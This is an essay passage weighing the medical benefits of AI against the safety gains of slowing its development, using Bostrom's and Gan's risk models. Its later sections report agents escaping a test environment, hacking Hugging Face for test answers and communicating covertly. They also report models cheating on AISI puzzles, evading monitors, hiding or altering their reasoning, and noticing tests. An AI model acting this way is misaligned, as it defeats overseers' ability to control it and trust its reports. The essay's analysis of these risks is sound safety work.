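He also lists what would hold AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data are scarce, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year.

Amodei worries less than most people about delays from clinical trials. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through in about a year.

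On that basis he expects AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to 150. He says there is "no guarantee" that people could then keep extending their lives indefinitely, and that he used no rigorous method to make the list.

Amodei made the best-known forecast of AI's medical benefits, and he still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years when he called for pacing AI development in September 2026. He would accept some delay to those benefits because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

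### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom asks how much risk would be worth taking for such benefits. He takes the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by their effect on people alive now, and leaves the effects on future generations for later work. His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

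(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives 1/m more years on average, so the rest of a life is worth q/m. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

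x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The table applies this to three possible gains. The middle row uses Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, which would give a person of average age about 117 more years.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is no better | Highest acceptable risk if each year is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 117 | 66% | 83% |
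| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up to near-certain death within months. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the Russian roulette one that other writers have used, in which a person can stay safe by refusing to play.

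Bostrom is right that doing nothing is not safe, but the patient in his analogy has months to live, while the average person has decades. Patients also consent to risks that fall on themselves, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would decide for eight billion people. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his fuller models, where developers can wait while safety improves, the best choice is often a short delay.

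### Testing the assumptions

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which require medicine to stop ageing and reverse it in people who are already old. There is little evidence yet that this is possible. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years, but neither shows that medicine can make old people young again. Even someone who gives rejuvenation a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects 20 extra years, gets a limit of 79%, because the small chance of a very long life dominates the average. This reliance on an unlikely outcome is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the conclusion.

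The limit depends less on how quickly the benefits arrive. If rejuvenation came 20 years after the launch and people kept dying at Bostrom's constant rate in the meantime, the limit would drop only from 97% to about 95%. Bostrom's calculation assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. But he doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach the whole world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face the same obstacles, even if it found ways to get through them faster.

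Bostrom also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes a constant 1-in-40 yearly chance of dying, which gives the right average number of years left but implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most of those who die are old. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but he uses the same rate in his models of when to launch, where it makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are.

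An average also doesn't show who gets the benefits. Suppose only one person in ten received the rejuvenating treatment and everyone else lived as before. The average gain would still be large enough to justify a 77% risk of killing everyone, and nine people in ten would bear that risk without benefiting. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. With a gain of 20 years, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, while a 20-year-old with 55 years left should accept only 27%. For the poor, the argument holds only if the treatments reach them. Amodei says that whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality.

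The calculation also assumes that failure would kill everyone instantly. If failure could mean surviving under permanent oppression, which many people would consider worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower.

Medicine without superintelligence could supply some of the gains. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half. If ordinary medicine gave people the 20 extra years in Bostrom's smaller example, superintelligence would add nothing and would not be worth any risk. Bostrom concedes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because fewer people would die in those 50 years than die in ten years now. He finds such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is decades away,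 but he does not estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because how much people lose by waiting depends on what they would get without superintelligence.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

Researchers have measured AI's progress most directly in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The program has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On 325 emergency cases it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost between a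 third and a half as much as the doctors' tests.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they worked alone on cases that specialists usually handle. It also used written records rather than live patients. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers chose emergency records with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. When a record did not answer a question, the software that held the patient's file could supply an answer that nobody had observed in the patient. The results show that AI can reach a diagnosis by reasoning from written information, but nobody has yet shown that patients do better as a result.

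Most of the accuracy came from the underlying AI model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, given only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the difficult cases right at an estimated $8,400 each. Adding Microsoft's panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got 46.4% right alone and nearly 69% with the panel. Better models do make better diagnoses, but GPT-5, which could do most of this, had been out since August 2025.

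Tests closer to real care have lagged further behind model releases. In April 2026, 19 months after OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported testing it on the written records of real emergency patients. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

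Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with people who had booked an appointment at a Beth Israel clinic. Of 114 participants, 98 completed both the chat and the visit. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one, though they recorded one invented fact and clarified medical points in five chats. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). Doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did. The study took place at a single site and did not show that patients became healthier.

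The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Heffernan reports in *AI is finding drugs faster* that this took about 18 months. By the company's own comparison, its projects reach a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average, while traditional methods take two and a half to four years. In a mid-stage trial, patients on 60 mg a day gained 98.4 ml of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 ml. The trial mainly tested safety, so the lung result is preliminary.

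The final trial began in September 2026. It will treat 320 patients at 47 sites in China for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). By Insilico's figures, AI saved one to three years at the start, which is less time than this trial alone will take.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), updated on 18 November, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though that depends on what counts as AI-discovered. In September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug that its developer found by combining computation with laboratory experiments. The FDA should decide early in 2027 on zasocitinib, whose discoverers used both machine learning and physics-based simulations.

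It is not yet clear that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than conventional ones. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that drugs from companies built around AI get through mid-stage trials 45% of the time, against 29% across the industry. A 2024 analysis found that they succeeded 40% of the time, about as often as conventional drugs, so much of the apparent advantage depends on which baseline is used. If the larger difference is real and later trials succeed at the usual rate, the share of drug candidates that win approval would rise from about 12% to 19%. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, says that too few AI-designed drugs have finished late-stage trials to show a higher success rate.

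The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at an industry event in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but not of patients. Some companies are trying to build patient models. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulated six trials before their results came out and predicted five correctly, which coin flips would match or beat about one time in nine.

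A Stanford team used 37,000 AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week. The agents found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and that switch on or off rather than varying gradually. The researchers say laboratory experiments and human trials still have to test these findings, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*.

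### Which benefits a slowdown would postpone

Slowing frontier AI development postpones only the benefits that need a better model than anyone has now. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments of its diagnostic system in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Hospitals could still run trials of the system and adopt it if every company stopped improving its models tomorrow. The rentosertib results would not be delayed either.

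| Benefit | What it is waiting for | Effect of a one-year slowdown at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with today's models | Trials with patients, adoption by hospitals | Little or none |
| Drugs already in trials | Patient follow-up, regulators' decisions | Little or none |
| Better choice of which drugs to test | Data on patients, and perhaps stronger models | Some delay |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's, rejuvenation | Discoveries nobody has made | Up to a year |

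Even for undiscovered cures, the delay could be shorter than the slowdown. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, new ones would have had to wait anyway. The consultancy McKinsey found that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but that most of it goes into tasks such as designing molecules rather than proving that drugs work. In the autumn of 2026, US regulators announced measures to speed up trials. Such measures could save lives sooner without a more capable model, and would also shorten the wait for whatever a more capable model discovers.

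The boundary is not sharp, because stronger AI could also speed up trials. Drugs that work much better need smaller trials, as Amodei argues, and better predictions would spare patients and researchers some failed trials. But a smaller trial is not always much shorter. Patients in rentosertib's trial have to take the drug for a year, however few enroll.

The effect on incomes would also depend on uptake. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of technologies that AI has accelerated. If those countries would otherwise grow at 5%, a one-year delay would leave incomes about an eighth lower for as long as the boom lasted. That would be a heavy loss for people who are poor now. An eighth is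 an upper estimate, because half of the growth comes from spreading technology, and people could start spreading existing tools during the delay.

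## What extra time does for safety research

Waiting leads to deaths, but it can also lower the chance of catastrophe, though only if safety researchers learn something useful in the meantime. How long developers should wait therefore depends on how quickly research makes the next system safer, and a simple formula can express this relationship.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, then lets developers choose the date. He keeps the person-affecting view, so the harm from waiting is the deaths of people alive now. Suppose that launching today would kill everyone with probability p, that safety research removes a fraction r of that risk each year, and that a fraction m of the population dies each year from ordinary causes.

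Waiting one more year makes a successful launch more likely by r × p. It also costs a fraction m of the population, but some of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the real loss is m × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m × (1 − p)

The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to

p = m / (m + r)

and that is the time to launch. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls steadily, it reaches this level after (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m + r) / m) years. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom cites a 2021 paper by Binder with a similar rule. In Binder's version, the danger that builds up during the wait is some other disaster that ends civilisation, rather than ordinary death.

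The table below is an illustration with made-up rates of safety progress. The launch risk starts at 50%, and m is Bostrom's 2.5% a year. The last column gives the chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch. Without any wait, that chance would be 50%.

| Rate of safety progress (r) | Fall in risk over one year | Risk at which waiting should stop | Best wait | Chance of surviving wait and launch |
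|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 71% | None | 50% |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk, so waiting longer adds little. When it is slow, more people die during each year of waiting than the research saves. The longest wait, about nine years, comes when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year. Long waits can also bring little benefit. In the third row, waiting eight years raises a person's chance of survival by only four percentage points.

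Bostrom's tables closely match the simple rule. With a starting risk of 50%, he finds that developers should launch at once if research removes 1% of the risk each year, and wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%, 3.9 years if it removes 50%, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. His waits are slightly longer than the rule implies because he also counts the years people live before the launch.

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the top of Hinton's range, waiting a year is worthwhile if that year of safety research removes more than about a tenth of the risk. At a 10% risk, the research has to remove more than about a fifth. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk.

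The best wait also depends on the death rate. At the real rate of about 0.75% a year, it grows from 1.9 years to 2.4 in the first row of the illustration and from 4.7 years to 7.0 in the second. The increase is larger still if safety progress is slow, although the death rate would rise during a very long wait as the people alive today grew old.

When safety research is slow, the best launch time also depends heavily on what people value. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once. That changes to waiting 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and back to launching at once if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now. When research removes half the risk each year, the same changes move the best wait only between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The case for waiting a few years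 is therefore solid if safety research is productive, but the formula is not a dependable guide if it isn't.

The best launch date can still be very dangerous. One version of Bostrom's model assumes that people value each extra year of life less the more years they already have, and that research removes 10% of the risk a year. In that version, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%.

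### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Bostrom expects moderate progress before the crucial system exists, because researchers can only study weaker systems and do not know how the crucial one will work. Once they have it, they can test it in a closed environment and use its abilities to speed up their work, so he expects a burst of progress, then a slowdown as they use up the easy improvements.

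He gives this pattern numbers, which are assumptions and not measurements. For a system that starts with a 50% risk, they work out as follows:

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

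Risk falls by 24 percentage points over the first 16 months of a pause and by six over the next five years. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

Bostrom then asks whether developers should also reach the crucial system sooner. In his example, getting there would normally take five years, during which safety research would remove 5% of the risk a year. With a starting risk of 50%, he finds that developers should skip the five years if they could and then pause for 1.3 years, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

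Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause depends on the high death rate he assumes. At that rate, a person alive today has a 72% chance of surviving to see a successful launch if developers hurry and then pause, compared with 68% if they take the full five years and then pause. With the real death rate, the chances are 73% if they hurry and 76% if they take the five years. Bostrom's full calculation also values later years less and assumes a better life after the launch, both of which favour hurrying. But the advantage of hurrying is too small to justify much confidence, especially as the size of the burst is a guess.

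The calculation also assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developers launch it. But they have to run the system to study it, and a capable one could escape or do damage during testing. If so, the pause adds a risk that grows with every month of testing. It might then be best to pause for less time, or to stop for longer before anyone builds the system.

Bostrom also considers tests that show how risky a system is. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps overall because developers can launch safer systems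 early and hold back riskier ones, provided they are willing to act on the results.

### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He says studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can examine how the behaviour arises and which kinds of training prevent it.

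This fits Bostrom's view that researchers learn more from studying systems closer to the dangerous ones. It also suggests that a pause can come too early, and Bostrom warns that people who found an early pause pointless might refuse a later one that would help.

But Amodei's comparison with bacteria may also apply to today's models. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every three and a half months, it will grow more than a hundredfold in two years. It grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models that Amodei fears could differ from today's almost as much as today's differ from those of 2023, so lessons from today's models might not apply to them. His best reply is that current models already deceive, cooperate in secret and break out of test environments, so researchers can at least work on real examples of the problem.

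The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every serious case of agents misbehaving and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would run the models involved and search the training data for the cause. These investigations take time, and a company that replaces its models every few months may move on to a different system before one is finished.

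The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already used a short pause to improve its security. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, and stopped its riskiest tests. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of this work by 1 October. The pause worked because AISI knew what it had to fix. This is good evidence that a short delay can improve security, but weak evidence that researchers would learn how to give a superintelligence good values during a longer one.

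Safety researchers also need compute, and a company could give them more without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but leaves people exposed to each dangerous system for longer. Moving compute from customers to safety research instead leaves the dates of the advances unchanged.

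In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 51% if the company moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, shifting compute this way lowers it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would lower either result by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumed risks, so they are not forecasts of the real danger. They show that a company could gain a lot of safety by using its compute better, and that it could start without waiting for an agreed slowdown.

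Gan also finds that slowing down is better if much of the progress in safety happens without dedicated compute, perhaps because people need time to think. In that case, extra months help more than extra chips, which add little.

### Doubts about whether time would help

Some people doubt that more safety research would make superintelligence safe at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By Bostrom's account, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically enhanced people of exceptional intelligence could help build it safely. This is also an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with the time, but it would take far longer than his year or two.

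Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good engineering and moderate caution could make the risk very small, as Amodei hopes. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so copying them across the industry would not be enough.

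If these critics are right, r in the formula is close to zero for any delay that governments are likely to accept. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, Bostrom's basic calculation favours launching at once, since waiting only adds deaths. When he values future years 3% less each year, it favours never launching. A modest delay isn't the best choice in either case. People who expect safety research to fail therefore have little reason to support a short slowdown for its own sake, though they may see it as a step towards a ban.

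Others think safety research works, but progresses only as fast as AI itself improves. Researchers may learn some things as time passes and others as AI becomes more capable. Slowing down gives them more time before a dangerous system arrives, but no more advances to learn from. Suppose a system is a year away and would have a 50% risk with no further safety research, but research at the current pace would lower that to 30% by the time it arrives. If developers took two years instead, the risk would fall to 18% if all the learning came with time, stay at 30% if all of it came with advances, and reach 24% if half came from each.

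Safety researchers may need a capable system to study without needing capability to keep rising. In that case, a pause at the right level of capability would help, as Bostrom suggests, because they could keep studying the same system. Slowing down is useless for safety only if researchers run out of things to learn from each system almost as soon as it appears. METR's unfinished work on why agents misbehave suggests that they don't run out that quickly.

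Some evidence also suggests that safety depends on how companies train their models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which five models had to solve cybersecurity puzzles by permitted means. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that much of the difference came from training methods. If so, researchers can make models more trustworthy without waiting for more capable ones, and extra time to improve training would help. But the study covered only five models released within a short period, and AISI warned that its monitor had probably missed some cheating.

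### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents ran on internal models that OpenAI had not intended to release. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they had been breaking into other systems for two months before the hack without anyone realising. They also gained access to computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of its internal data to the public internet.

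OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and shared more than 70,000 notes and messages. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI admitted it had missed early signs. The agents' activity had caused an outage, and security staff responded to it without understanding the extent of the activity.

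Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them into its offices for only a few days and limited their investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express. They analysed the records partly with AI models similar to those involved. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis often gave too much credence to the agents' own justifications. This is a reason for caution about Bostrom's forecast of a burst of safety progress, which relies partly on using the new system to study itself.

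Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down are the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. The incident itself did little economic damage.

The incident is strong evidence against treating a model as harmless before its release, which is a weakness in any plan to hurry towards a dangerous system and pause only once it exists. It is less clear evidence about the models' values. Some of the failures were ordinary, such as weak isolation and slow detection, and OpenAI has promised to fix them with stricter controls and more compute for monitoring. The agents' willingness to break in is a deeper problem, because those fixes don't change what a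 model will try to do.

METR's report on frontier model risks, published in May, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In one of Anthropic's tests, by contrast, a model stopped itself when it detected that it was on the open internet without permission, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. In the two months between METR's report and OpenAI's disclosure, companies did not use the warning well enough to prevent a much larger incident. Extra time would help only if they acted faster on what they learned.

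### Whether safety is keeping up

Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave as they want, so they watch what it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often have one AI system read another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

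Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor have declined, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May. Without writing any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. A model that can do that much thinking without writing it down can also plan more without leaving a record.

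In another AISI test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to ifeng. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test measured what the model can do when told to escape with its safeguards switched off, and does not show that it would try this in normal use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

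Tests are also becoming less informative. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is less reliable evidence of how it will behave after release. This weakens Bostrom's proposal to let test results decide when to launch.

Newer models behave better in some ways. The table compares three OpenAI models, using figures from OpenAI and AISI reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* and The Decoder.

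| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions to alter its written reasoning | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software projects | 0%, in fewer runs | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Cheated in AISI's cybersecurity puzzles | 11.4% | 12.6% | No figure |
| Serious warnings in simulated coding work at OpenAI | No figure | Baseline | About half as many |

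The last row comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, so it probably reflects everyday work better than the tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Astra also resisted users' attempts to bypass its safeguards better than Sol did. But if the warnings depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of the improvement may only mean that Astra reveals less there. The simulated attacks became much rarer when researchers told Astra that anything they had not listed was off limits, so clearer instructions can prevent some bad behaviour with little effort. The evidence suggests that Astra is worse on rare, serious failures, because it is better at carrying out an attack and at hiding its reasoning.

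Models' reasoning seems to be getting harder to monitor because of the same advances that make them more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Training by trial and reward, and training on text that other models produced, can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect. It is looking for other ways to monitor models, including reading their internal activity directly.

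AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that oversight is all the more important because nobody has worked out how to make models reliably do what people intend. Monitoring still works when bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it is getting harder, and AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself. This is a reason to slow down before the next large advance in capability, while researchers can still read much of what models are thinking and have time to develop other methods. It is also a reason not to rush to build the most dangerous system in order to study it, because by then one of the best tools for studying it may no longer work.

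## Why slower progress can raise some risks

A slowdown postpones cures and allows more time for research, but it also prolongs people's exposure to AI systems that may already be dangerous. How much that longer exposure matters depends on whether the danger comes from having such systems or from building the next ones.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state hazards, which build up with time, from step hazards, which come with a change. Living in a house with faulty wiring is a state hazard, because every month brings another chance of fire. Landing a plane is a step hazard, because a pilot who makes ten landings runs about the same risk whether the landings are spread over a week or a year.

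*State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step hazard. But AI brings both state and step hazards, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes. The state hazard is that a model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer people run it. The step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. State hazard can begin before a company releases a model, as when OpenAI's agents spent two months breaking into other systems before anyone noticed.

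Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, because developers still make the same advances. A pause postpones those advances and their step hazard, but state hazard continues in the meantime.

### An illustration with numbers

A hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11%. The probability is a little lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once.

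Gan splits H into two sums:

H = (state hazard per month × months spent, summed over every level of ability) + (step hazard, summed over every advance)

Only the first sum contains time. Purely as an illustration, suppose that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so H is 1.386, and that each kind of hazard contributes half of H. Then suppose developers take twice as long.

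| Case | State hazard | Step hazard | Total H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Twice as long, nothing learned | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 87.5% |
| Twice as long, safety research quarters the hazard throughout | 0.347 | 0.173 | 0.520 | 41% |

So the same slowdown can make the world much more dangerous or much safer, depending on what researchers learn. In this example, they have to remove a third of the hazard for the slower path to be as safe as the faster one, whatever the starting risk. With a starting risk of 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, doubling the time without learning anything would raise the chance of catastrophe to 22%, and removing a third of the hazard would bring it back to 15%.

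The share of the danger that research must remove to offset a doubling of the time depends on how much of the danger is state hazard. It is 9% if a tenth of the danger is state hazard, and half if all of it is. Nobody has measured the division, and Gan's even split is an assumption. But a slowdown that doubles the time and more than halves the hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe whatever the division.

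The illustration also spreads the hazard and the protection evenly, which is unrealistic. Stronger systems are probably more dangerous, so the timing of a pause matters. A year with a system whose hazard is 0.002 a month carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, while a year with one whose hazard is 0.05 a month carries a 45% chance. Bostrom favours pausing once the crucial system exists, so his pause would come when each month of waiting is most dangerous.

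Developers can reduce that danger by restricting how they use the system, for example by running only a few isolated copies, and only for safety research. A late pause would be much riskier if millions of customers kept using the model.

### Dangers from outside AI

Waiting also gives other disasters more time to happen. Bostrom hopes a superintelligence that did what people wanted would help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Each year of delay would be another year without that help.

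*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses rough estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for the other risks that a delay would prolong. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, at about 1 in 10,000 per century (0.0001% a year) from all natural dangers together and about 1 in 1,000 per century (0.001% a year) from nuclear war. The paper supposes that a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about 1%, which would far outweigh the extra danger from nature or nuclear war.

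That comparison may be too favourable to waiting. The paper also gives 1 in 10,000 per century for pandemics, the same as for all natural dangers together, which suggests that it leaves out engineered viruses. Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow. He also worries that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, launch swarms of autonomous drones or set off a major war. Yet doubling the death rate in his model to represent such a period shortens the best pause only modestly.

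Forecasters give much higher numbers for a broader set of events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses their answers to estimate the yearly chance that the world leaves its present course, which includes any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The estimate is about 0.15% for superforecasters and 0.7% for subject experts. Both figures also include the chance of a burst of AI-driven economic growth, so the risk from sources other than AI must be smaller.

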